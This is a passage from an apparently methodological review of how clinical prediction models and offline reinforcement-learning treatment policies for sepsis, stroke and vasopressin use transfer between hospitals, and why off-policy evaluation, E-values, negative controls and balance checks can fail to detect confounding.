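A model's performance can drop sharply when it moves between countries. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) moved a septic shock model between the Boston and Amsterdam intensive-care databases and also trained a version on both.

| Training data | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Amsterdam |
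|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

In both cities, the combined model did better than the other city's model but worse than the local one. The combined model's training data included patients from each hospital where the researchers tested it, so these scores do not show how it would do at a third hospital.

Tan and colleagues also shuffled the values of each input to see how much the model relied on it. Some laboratory results that helped at the source hospital were useless or misleading at the other. Different measurement habits may partly explain this, since blood urea nitrogen was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data but only 0.5% of the Boston data. Septic shock was also much rarer in Amsterdam, so the patients may have differed.

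Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, ran a better test of training on several hospitals. They used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases: Amsterdam, a Swiss hospital, Boston and the multi-hospital eICU collection. Models trained on one database lost up to 0.21 when tested on another. The researchers then trained models on three databases and tested them on the fourth. The ranges below cover all four databases:

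| Prediction | AUROC when trained on the same database | AUROC when trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.83–0.89 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Sepsis | 0.74–0.82 | 0.71–0.79 |

Combining databases narrowed the gap but did not close it. The combined models did about as well as the best model trained on any one of the other databases. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which hospital's model will suit a new one. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that a larger collection is more likely to include a hospital similar to the new one. This fits earlier work on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, where models transferred well between US regions.

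However, the combined models often overestimated risk at the new hospital and needed adjustment. Combining data from different hospitals can also create a shortcut, as in Zech's experiment when pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other.

### Other reasons for a change in score

A model's score can drop even within the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from one institution, each covering a different period of the pandemic. The model scored 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on the other.

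The internal score may also be too high because of a mistake in testing. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes an eye-disease model with internal AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. In a clinical test, it was right in only 64.7% of 68 cases. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the difference between these figures does not show how much performance fell. The developers had let images from the same patient appear in both the training and test data. When they separated the patients in a further experiment, the average AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.934 without any change of hospital. Another measure, which gives equal weight to rare and common diseases, fell from 0.931 to 0.623.

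A model can also score as well at a new hospital as it did on its original data and still do worse than a model trained locally. A sepsis model that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on eICU data scored 0.749 on that data and 0.769 in Boston, where a model trained on local data scored 0.824. Sepsis was easier to predict in Boston, and the eICU model missed much of that advantage. The researchers recommend training a local model for comparison wherever there are enough patients.

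### Accurate predictions and harmful treatment

A model can predict accurately at every hospital and still lead to bad treatment decisions. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could still test well at many hospitals, because they all use chest tubes. But it might miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and most needs a tube, because that patient does not have one yet. The asthma rule had a similar fault, since it also reflected the treatment patients had received.

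Acting on a model's predictions can make it look more accurate while more patients die. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients have severe disease and half have mild disease. A treatment lowers mortality in severe cases from 90% to 70% but does not change the 20% mortality in mild cases. A model correctly predicts a higher risk of death for the severe cases. The hospital then decides that treating high-risk patients is pointless and stops.

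| Hospital and treatment | Deaths in severe cases | Deaths in mild cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, everyone treated | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |
| First hospital, only mild cases treated | 90% | 20% | 0.85 |
| Second hospital, everyone treated | 50% | 40% | 0.55 |

The decision causes ten more deaths per hundred patients, but the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.85 because the extra deaths are among patients the model had already ranked as high risk. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would see an improvement.

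A model can also predict poorly at a new hospital even though the best policy is unchanged. At the second hospital in the table, mortality in severe and mild cases is almost the same, perhaps because of other illnesses that the model does not take into account, so the model is barely better than guessing there. But if the treatment still prevents 20 deaths per hundred severe cases and none in mild ones, the best policy at both hospitals is to treat the severe cases.

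## Why tests on past records can miss the fault

Developers usually test a learned policy by estimating from old records how patients would have fared under it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied only on old records, three tested their policies on people, and two used a simulator.

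A test on past records uses the same kind of data that the policy was trained on, so a false link that distorted the policy can also distort the test result.

### Weighted importance sampling

The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors treated them as the new policy would have, and less or none to the others.

The analyst first estimates the behaviour policy, π<sub>b</sub>(a | s), from the records. At each decision, the analyst takes the treatment the patient actually received and divides the new policy's probability of choosing it by the clinicians' probability. Multiplying these ratios over all of patient *i*'s decisions gives the patient's weight:

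w<sub>i</sub> = ∏<sub>k</sub> π(a<sub>ik</sub> | s<sub>ik</sub>) / π<sub>b</sub>(a<sub>ik</sub> | s<sub>ik</sub>)

The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards, G<sub>i</sub>:

V = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>G<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a policy always gives a drug that clinicians gave to one in five patients of a certain kind. Each patient who received it has a weight of 5 and stands in for four similar patients who did not. This works only if those four would have responded the same way, which requires the records to contain every confounder.

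### A test of the kidney disease rule

For example, researchers could test the rule "treat every patient with kidney disease" on the records of 2,000 new patients from hospitals A and B, where doctors' habits have not changed. The records do not name the hospital.

Half of these patients received the drug, so the clinicians' probability of giving it appears to be 0.5 for everyone. Treated patients have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and untreated patients have a weight of zero. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 290 died, so the estimated mortality under the rule is (2 × 290) / (2 × 1,000) = 29%. Under the clinicians' decisions, 650 of the 2,000 patients died, or 32.5%. The rule therefore appears to save 3.5 lives per hundred patients, but 35% of patients would actually die under it, which is 2.5 more deaths per hundred than under the clinicians' decisions.

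If the records named the hospital, the same method would give the right answer. The weights would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 for treated patients at A and 1/0.2 = 5 for those at B. The weighted deaths would be 200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 700 out of 2,000.

Analysts often report an effective sample size alongside the estimate, to show how many patients it really rests on. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula:

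ESS = (Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>²

If a few patients have very large weights, this number is small and the estimate depends heavily on chance. But a large number does not mean that the estimate is right:

| Records | Weight at A | Weight at B | Estimated mortality | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital not named | 2 | 2 | 29% | 1,000 |
| Hospital named | 1.25 | 5 | 35% | 640 |

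The wrong estimate has the larger effective sample size, because leaving out the hospital makes the weights equal.

More patients would not help either. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate runs from about 26% to 32% with 1,000 treated patients and from 28.7% to 29.3% with 100,000, and neither interval contains the true figure of 35%.

Data with a different bias could expose the problem. If A had treated 20% of its patients and B 80%, the same test would estimate mortality under the rule at 41%. An analyst who saw both 29% and 41% would know that something was wrong. New patients from hospitals with unchanged habits would not reveal this discrepancy.

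### Long sequences of decisions

Weights become much less stable when each patient's treatment involves many decisions. Suppose a policy recommends one treatment in each state, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. After ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 has received the recommended treatment every time. After 18 decisions, or three days with one decision every four hours, only about one in 260,000 has. All the other patients have a weight of zero.

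Sun and Tang avoid zero weights by testing a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 90% of the time and the clinicians' habits 10% of the time. They also cap very large weights. These adjustments keep more patients in the estimate, but the estimate then applies to a slightly different policy, and the cap adds some bias.

Past records can provide too little usable data to test even a policy that makes only two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested a policy for stroke drugs on 44,894 patients and found an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21%. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The policy often recommended an anticoagulant alone, which doctors had given to only 2.5% of patients.

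### Fitted Q-evaluation

Because of this, Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which uses no weights. It estimates action values for a policy that has already been chosen:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ<sub>a′</sub> π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)]

A value learner uses a similar equation. But it takes the highest value available in the next state, while fitted Q-evaluation averages the values of the treatments that the policy would give there.

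The software starts with a guess at the values. For each recorded decision, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state under the policy. It then fits a model to these totals and repeats the process until the values settle. The policy's overall score is its average value across the patients' first recorded states.

The method uses every recorded decision, even when few patients followed the policy throughout. But the model has to extrapolate for treatments that are rare in the records.

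It does not remove confounding. The kidney disease rule involves a single decision, so the value of treating is estimated as the average outcome among treated patients, which again gives a mortality of 29%.

In the earlier invented sepsis example, the learned policy gives less fluid and then no vasopressor. Fitted Q-evaluation would predict 72% survival under this policy, but true survival is 60%, lower than the 65% under the doctors' own decisions. The prediction is too high because fitted Q-evaluation, like the learning algorithm, wrongly attributes the survival of milder cases to the lack of a vasopressor.

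Some developers skip this step and report the learner's own action values. These tend to be too high, because the learner picks treatments that did well by chance. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Scores that depend on the test

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, varying the learning algorithm, the reward and the method of off-policy evaluation. The algorithms' performance changed considerably with these choices, and under some of them a policy that picked doses at random outscored the learned policies. A random policy ignores the patient's condition, so a test that ranks it higher is hard to trust.

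Missing data can also make a random policy look good. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from MIMIC-III so that anyone could compare policies. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations, of which only 2,238 appeared more than 20 times in the records. The benchmark's builders had to make up what happens after the other combinations.

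By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common treatments in the same state. The software also offers a harsher rule, under which any rare treatment leads to death. Estimated survival depends heavily on which rule the user picks:

| Policy | Rare treatments have average effects | Rare treatments lead to death |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 78% | 42% |
| Random treatment | 78% | 1% |

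The default rule makes random treatment look as good as the clinicians' care, and we cannot tell from the records which rule is closer to the truth. Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range for each policy instead of a single score. One policy is then certain to be better only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. Of the comparisons in which at least one policy used rare treatments, only 6.6% met this standard without further assumptions.

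These ranges account for missing support but not for confounding, because they rely on the outcomes of common treatments in the records being correct. In the kidney disease example, half the patients received the drug, so the range would shrink to the wrong answer of 29%.

### Errors in timing

A test can also repeat a mistake made while preparing the data. Most sepsis policies use four-hour blocks, and a block may contain measurements taken before and after a dose. If the patient's state includes blood pressure readings taken after a vasopressor was started, it already reflects the drug's effect. The policy then learns from information that a doctor would not have had when choosing the dose.

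Luo and colleagues removed an obvious case of this overlap when they prepared their sepsis data. The patient's state had included the total fluid given in the block, which was also part of the treatment the policy was supposed to choose.

A common remedy, which Sun and Tang use, is to pair the measurements in one block with the treatment in the next, but this can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 1 p.m. and a nurse increases the insulin at 1.30 p.m. If both fall in the block from noon to 4 p.m., the software pairs the extra insulin with the normal blood sugar from the morning. The rise that prompted the extra insulin then looks like a result of it.

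Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in MIMIC-IV, among intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. When a blood sugar reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same block, the processed data reversed their order. This happened to more than 70% of these pairs, and more often with longer blocks. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

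The researchers then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A simulated clinician treated 30 virtual patients at irregular intervals. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions divided into blocks, then tested each resulting policy on the virtual patients.

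Policies trained on records grouped into four-hour blocks all did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. But fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. On the original records, its predictions for the two value-learning algorithms were reasonably accurate.

This is unusually direct evidence that a retrospective test can fail, because the researchers could compare each prediction with what then happened. The error may be larger or smaller in hospitals, because the simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulator also records far less about each patient than an intensive care unit does.

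Shorter blocks may reduce the problem. Sun and Tang compared sepsis treatment policies that used blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, and the one-hour and two-hour policies tended to score best. However, those scores also came from off-policy evaluation on old records.

### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

Rhee's study shows how a confounded result can pass a standard test with a very low p-value. The data came from a stroke registry at 20 large hospitals in South Korea. The patients had ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covered the 44,894 patients admitted from April 2018 on. The policy chose among six drug options in the acute phase and again at discharge. The options combined antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants, which help prevent clots, with statins, which lower cholesterol.

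The reward was based on disability after three months, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Each point changed the reward by about 0.167, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. In a second version, Rhee also penalised marked worsening within the first 72 hours.

According to fitted Q-evaluation, the policy trained on the second version outperformed the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This difference is only about 0.06 points on the disability scale, but the p-value makes it look like a reliable finding.

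Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To check, Rhee trained a model to forecast each patient's disability from 743 baseline characteristics, leaving out treatment. The forecasts explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then rewarded the policy only for results that were better than forecast, and treated early worsening in the same way. The apparent improvement shrank:

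| Reward | Apparent gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Three-month outcome and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome, relative to forecast | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Three-month outcome and early worsening, both relative to forecast | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
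| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, relative to forecast | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

In principle, subtracting a forecast from each patient's reward should not change the gap between the policy and the doctors. A patient's forecast is the same whoever chooses the treatment, so the subtraction lowers both average rewards by the same amount. If the estimated gap shrinks, the original analysis probably had not fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. One possible reason is that the policy's description of a patient used only 421 characteristics, while the forecasts used 743.

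Other changes may have contributed. Each reward produced a new policy, so the rows of the table do not all describe the same one. The corrected three-month reward also dropped the penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. The one-year comparison is more convincing because its rewards never included the penalty or bonus, and the gain disappeared entirely.

The corrected results do not prove that the policy was useless. The confidence interval for the fully corrected three-month result includes gains of up to 0.007, and Rhee accepts that the study could have missed a small improvement. The correction may also remove some real benefit from the estimate. If doctors tend to give a helpful drug to a certain kind of patient, a forecast for those patients will already include part of the drug's effect. Rhee estimates that up to 27% of a real benefit could be lost this way, assuming that treatment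 helps all patients equally. Allowing for that loss would raise the estimate from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of one point's worth of reward.

An apparent difference between hospitals also disappeared. At first, the policy seemed to offer the largest gains at hospitals where doctors agreed with it least, with a correlation of −0.495 across the 20 hospitals (p = 0.027). A health system might have taken this as a reason to introduce it there first. With the corrected reward, the correlation was −0.026 (p = 0.915). The severity of patients' strokes may not fully explain the original correlation, because that figure came from the learner's own action values, the least reliable of the methods Rhee compared.

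### E-values

An E-value measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away a result. If RR is the ratio of the risks in the two groups, expressed as a number above 1, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the pooled records from hospitals A and B, 36% of untreated patients and 29% of treated patients died. The ratio of these death rates is 1.24, so the E-value is 1.79. A confounder could explain away the drug's apparent benefit if it were linked to both treatment and death by risk ratios of at least 1.79. Which hospital a patient was in meets this condition, because treated patients were four times as likely as untreated patients to be at A, and untreated patients were twice as likely to die at B as at A.

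The E-value does not reveal whether such a confounder exists. The analyst has to judge that from knowledge of the hospitals.

In the stroke study, the result of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out almost any plausible confounder. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the problem because E-values concern factors missing from the records, whereas stroke severity was recorded and had distorted the reward. E-values rest on the assumption that the analysis has dealt properly with everything recorded. They are also calculated from the estimate, so a bias that makes the estimate larger raises the E-value and makes the result look more robust. When Rhee added early worsening to the reward, the E-value rose from 4.70 to 18.37.

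The figure of 18.37 has another weakness. A policy's gain in average reward is not a risk ratio, so Rhee had to convert it, using a formula that the paper acknowledges is non-standard:

RR = exp(gain / standard error)

Rhee calculated the standard error as if the 15 training runs provided three independent results. Counting all 15 as independent raises the E-value from 18 to 302, although the gain is still 0.0101. The E-value changes because it was calculated from the standard error, which describes how precise an estimate is rather than how large the effect is. An E-value calculated this way therefore gives little idea of how strong a confounder would need to be to explain the gain.

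### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, something other than the treatment must have caused it.

For the kidney disease drug, an analyst could check for confounding by comparing treated and untreated patients' hospital stays in the year before treatment, which the drug cannot have affected. Suppose 20% of A's patients and 40% of B's had such a stay. In the pooled records, the figure would be 24% among treated patients and 36% among untreated patients. The drug would appear to have prevented hospital stays that happened before anyone took it, which would reveal the confounding even though the records do not name the hospital.

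A negative control can reveal bias only if the confounder also affects the control outcome. If 30% of patients at both hospitals had an earlier stay, the analyst would find no difference, but the estimated effect on deaths would be just as wrong. Finding no difference therefore does not rule out bias.

Analysts can also check their methods against an effect that trials have established. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form. But in a separate analysis of the Korean registry, the repeat stroke rate appeared one percentage point higher among patients with atrial fibrillation who received them (p = 0.019), even after adjustment. Rhee attributes this mainly to confounding by indication, since the treated patients had more severe strokes, and notes that only 527 patients had gone without the drugs.

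### Balance checks

Weighting is supposed to make patients who received different treatments comparable. A balance check tests this by comparing the groups' recorded characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, after weighting. If the groups still differ, the weights are wrong. The check does not use outcomes, so an analyst can run it before seeing whether the policy appears to work.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied the check to sepsis records with up to 18 four-hour blocks and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Earlier studies of this kind had not reported this check. The 25 combinations give 625 possible treatment sequences over two blocks and 15,625 over three, so very few patients share the same sequence for long.

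On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two blocks. When the researchers considered fluid alone, with five levels, the improvement lasted four blocks. Even where weighting helped in the full analysis, the remaining differences exceeded the usual limit.

Two common ways of stabilising the weights hid the problem without solving it. The first caps large weights. Over a long treatment sequence, nearly every patient's weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally. The second divides each weight by the total weight of patients who had the same treatment sequence. If only one patient had that sequence, the result is 1 whatever the original weight was. In both cases, the check then compares the unweighted groups.

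Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the existing checks do not work for such long sequences. Their results do not show which explanation is right. Either way, developers cannot cite balance as evidence that their estimates are sound.

Passing the check would not be enough either. It can detect hidden confounders, as Spear and colleagues suggest, but only if they are among the characteristics being compared. In the kidney disease example, treated and untreated patients could match on everything in the records even though 80% of one group and 20% of the other were at hospital A.

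Balance checks did expose differences between hospitals in the Korean registry. Rhee had hoped to use the hospitals' prescribing habits as a natural experiment. If the hospitals saw similar patients and differed only in how often they prescribed anticoagulants, the choice of hospital would work like a lottery for the drug. Among 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation, 10 of 28 balance checks found significant differences linked to the hospital's prescribing rate, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Rhee concluded that hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants also differed in other ways that affected recovery, and did not treat the resulting estimate as causal.

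## Tests of learned treatment policies at other hospitals

Researchers usually test a treatment policy at another hospital by applying it to that hospital's old records. Some then use off-policy evaluation, and others do a concordance study, which compares patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment with those who did not.

Doctors did not use the policy to treat patients in any of the external tests below, so the tests did not measure whether it harmed anyone at the new hospital.

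### Early tests on a second database

When the AI Clinician's developers tested their policy on the Philips archive of US intensive-care units, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended. The test left out units with sparse drug and fluid records, so it provides little evidence of how the policy would perform at hospitals that keep poorer records.

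Roggeveen and colleagues (2021), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model*, trained a policy for fluids and vasopressors on Boston records and applied it to the Amsterdam database. The patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between the two cities, but the policy scored higher than the doctors in off-policy evaluation in both.

*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy called WD3QNE. Its training uses clinicians' decisions for patients with mild organ failure and a value learner for the rest. In Boston, its estimated survival was 97.8%, compared with 83.3% for the doctors. On 1,500 patients from the Philips archive, it was 95.8%.

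The small drop is weak evidence of successful transfer because Wu and colleagues chose 1,500 patients with fewer missing values. They also compared the policy there only with other algorithms, so the test does not show whether it would have done better than the hospitals' own doctors. The Boston estimate is hard to believe because it implies that better doses of two familiar treatments would cut deaths from 16.7% to 2.2%.

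In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, Choi, Oh and colleagues trained a policy on 16,744 Boston admissions and tested it by concordance on 14,875 sepsis patients from the 208 hospitals in eICU. Among patients who had received the recommended dose, 87.2% survived on average, compared with 80.2% of all the sepsis patients in eICU.

The paper reports a gain of up to 9.81 percentage points, which is the result from the most favourable of 2,000 random samples, each containing half of the eICU patients. The average gain was 7.0 points. The reported p-value, below 0.001, means little because the test treated the 2,000 samples as independent even though they reused the same patients.

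Some variables were missing from eICU altogether. Choi and colleagues filled these gaps with a median value, so the policy could not distinguish patients who differed only in those variables.

### Patients who happened to receive the recommended dose

Patients whose treatment matches a policy may differ from other patients in ways that affect survival. In the Boston data, doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of four-hour blocks. The policy matched 67% of those decisions, but its match rate averaged only 20.5% across the higher dose levels. These figures imply that about 95% of the matching vasopressor decisions were decisions to give none.

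Patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill, so the matched patients probably had a better outlook from the start. Choi and colleagues compared survival rates without adjusting for severity. They acknowledge that their estimate is not the survival rate a clinical trial would measure.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose vasopressors make no difference to survival. A unit has 800 patients with mild sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 200 with severe sepsis, of whom 50% die. Doctors withhold vasopressors from 700 of the mild cases and 50 of the severe ones. Researchers then test a policy of never giving the drug.

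The policy recommends the treatment that 750 of the 1,000 patients received. Of those 750, 95 die, so 87% survive, compared with 82% of all 1,000 patients. A policy that ignores the patient's condition therefore appears to save five lives per hundred patients.

Choi and colleagues also found that survival was highest when the actual dose equalled the recommended one, and fell as the difference grew. That pattern can arise in the same way. In the invented example, the recommended dose is zero, so patients given any vasopressor are further from it than patients given none, and they are also sicker.

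Adjusting for recorded severity makes a concordance study more convincing, but three problems remain. The records may omit whatever led some doctors to choose the recommended treatment. Doctors who agree with a policy may also give better care in general. And few or no patients received the treatments in a policy's most unusual recommendations, so the study cannot test the advice that would change practice most.

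Park and colleagues note a wider conflict in the evidence on sepsis policies. Retrospective measures show lower mortality when doctors' treatment agrees with the policies, but studies with clinicians suggest that their recommendations are often spurious.

### The AI Clinician in emergency departments

Many key decisions in sepsis care come before a patient reaches intensive care. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether emergency department data are adequate for the AI Clinician and, as its title indicates, reports difficulties. Komorowski, who led the AI Clinician's development, co-wrote the paper.

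Moving the policy from intensive care to the emergency department is hard even within a single hospital. The policy uses 48 variables to assign each patient to a state, but few test results are available for someone who has just arrived. It was also trained on patients whom doctors had admitted to intensive care, so its training data left out those who improved after early treatment and went to an ordinary ward. An emergency department has to treat those patients too.

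### The OVISS vasopressin rule

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for transfer. It concerns vasopressin, a hormone that doctors may add when noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor, does not raise blood pressure enough. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin but give little help on when to start.

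The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals who had septic shock and were already receiving noradrenaline. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin. It did not choose the dose or when to stop.

*OVISS*, an appraisal on the critical care review site The Bottom Line, lists the algorithm's rewards. The algorithm lost 20 points if the patient died and gained one for each hour of survival. It gained another three if the organ failure score improved over the next six hours, and one each for a fall in lactate, a fall in the noradrenaline dose, and a rise in blood pressure to at least 65 millimetres of mercury.

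Kalimouttou and colleagues then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals:

| Data | Hospitals | Patients | Doctors started vasopressin | Rule recommended vasopressin | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (training) | 5 | 3,608 | 25% | – | 44% |
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 1 | 3,056 | 48% | 87% | 38% |
| eICU | 208 | 910 | 20% | 89% | 28% |
| Pittsburgh health system | 18 | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 43% |

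Across the three external datasets, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients would usually have started vasopressin while on a lower dose of noradrenaline (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 under the doctors) and slightly earlier (four hours after shock began, compared with five). But in Boston, they would have started it an hour later than they did under the doctors.

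In off-policy evaluation by weighted importance sampling, the rule scored 31 reward points more than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the concordance analysis, the odds of death in hospital were lower when the doctors' decision in a given hour matched the rule, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). The result was in the same direction in all three datasets.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of raw survival rates, because the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, including those that changed from hour to hour. The hospitals also had different habits, with doctors typically starting vasopressin at a noradrenaline dose of 0.6 in Pittsburgh and 0.14 in California. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, calls the study "outstanding and well-designed."

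The test included many hospitals, but 91% of the external patients came from Boston or Pittsburgh, and the 208 eICU hospitals supplied an average of only about four patients each. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock by the standard criteria in MIMIC-IV and eICU, so some of these patients may not have had it.

The datasets also differ in ventilator use, which was one of the inputs to the rule. In Pittsburgh, 75% of patients were on a ventilator at some point, compared with 9% in Boston. A gap that wide probably reflects how the data were recorded or extracted as well as how doctors treated patients.

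The evidence from the home hospitals was weaker. In 628 California patients held out of training, the rule's estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. The sample was too small to show whether the rule was better or worse than the doctors there.

### What agreement meant in OVISS

In 2,362 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it at some point, but they started it in the recommended hour in only 338 (14%). Most of the agreement between the rule and the doctors must therefore have come from other hours, such as those in which the rule did not recommend starting vasopressin and doctors did not start it. The odds ratio of 0.81 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of starting vasopressin when the rule recommended it.

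The rule's main recommendation also had little support. The rule advised vasopressin for 8,884 external patients, but doctors gave the drug to only 3,186 patients in total, so at least 5,698 of those for whom the rule recommended it never received it. The Bottom Line points out that the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, had no penalty for choosing treatments that were absent from the records.

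The researchers also capped very large weights. The Bottom Line notes that readers need to know how many weights they capped to judge how much bias this added.

Decisions to limit care could also have affected the result. If doctors decide not to add more drugs for a dying patient while the rule recommends vasopressin, the patient counts as a case of disagreement followed by death, although the decision to limit treatment may explain both the disagreement and the death. The exclusions that The Bottom Line lists, such as missing laboratory values and repeat episodes of shock, would not remove such patients.

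Agreement with the rule was associated with much lower odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49). That interval is surprisingly narrow, given that fewer than 2,000 of the external patients received such treatment. The analysis may have counted repeated hours from the same patients as independent.

### Could confounding explain the result?

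Kalimouttou and colleagues accept that confounding could have affected both the rule and its tests. Their data did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control. Murray and colleagues add that antibiotics and the results of bacterial cultures were also missing. A hospital that treats infections quickly may also start vasopressin early, and its patients could do better because of the antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring and more vigilant care.

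The reported E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement with the rule and death by risk ratios of 1.46 could explain away the association. This value is consistent with the standard conversion for common outcomes, which turns an odds ratio of 0.81 into a risk ratio of about 0.90. A weaker factor, with risk ratios of 1.27, could make the result statistically insignificant. This second E-value comes from the same calculation applied to 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect.

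In the study's data, mortality was about 1.5 times as high in Pittsburgh as in eICU, and doctors in Boston started vasopressin more than twice as often as those in eICU. Analysing each dataset separately removes these differences, but not similar ones among the 18 Pittsburgh hospitals.

The researchers checked for this by adding characteristics of the hospitals and intensive care units to the Pittsburgh analysis, which gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). They describe this as consistent with their main result. The effect is in the same direction and the interval includes 0.81, but it also includes 1, or no effect. The evidence of benefit in the largest external dataset was therefore no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for where patients received care.

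They also ran two negative controls. In the first, they checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no significant association. This test has little power to detect the relevant confounding, because severe illness or late antibiotics could make death more likely without affecting whether it happened in an odd or even hour.

The second control, a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, is more informative. Following this rule was not significantly associated with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), so the method did not make every early-treatment rule look good. If decisions to limit care had strongly distorted the results, following this rule should have looked protective too. However, doctors may also give vasopressin very early to the sickest patients, and this opposite bias could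 have cancelled out the first.

### Rewards, time steps and simpler rules

The association was no longer significant when the researchers changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour steps, or gave each part of the reward the same weight. With the lower discount factor, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

Changing the discount factor changes the objective the policy is trained on, so this result is not necessarily evidence against the original rule. With hourly steps, a reward one day away keeps 79% of its value at a factor of 0.99, but only 29% at 0.95. Murray and colleagues recommend testing factors as low as 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.7, a death six hours away would keep only 12% of its weight, so survival would have little influence on a policy trained this way.

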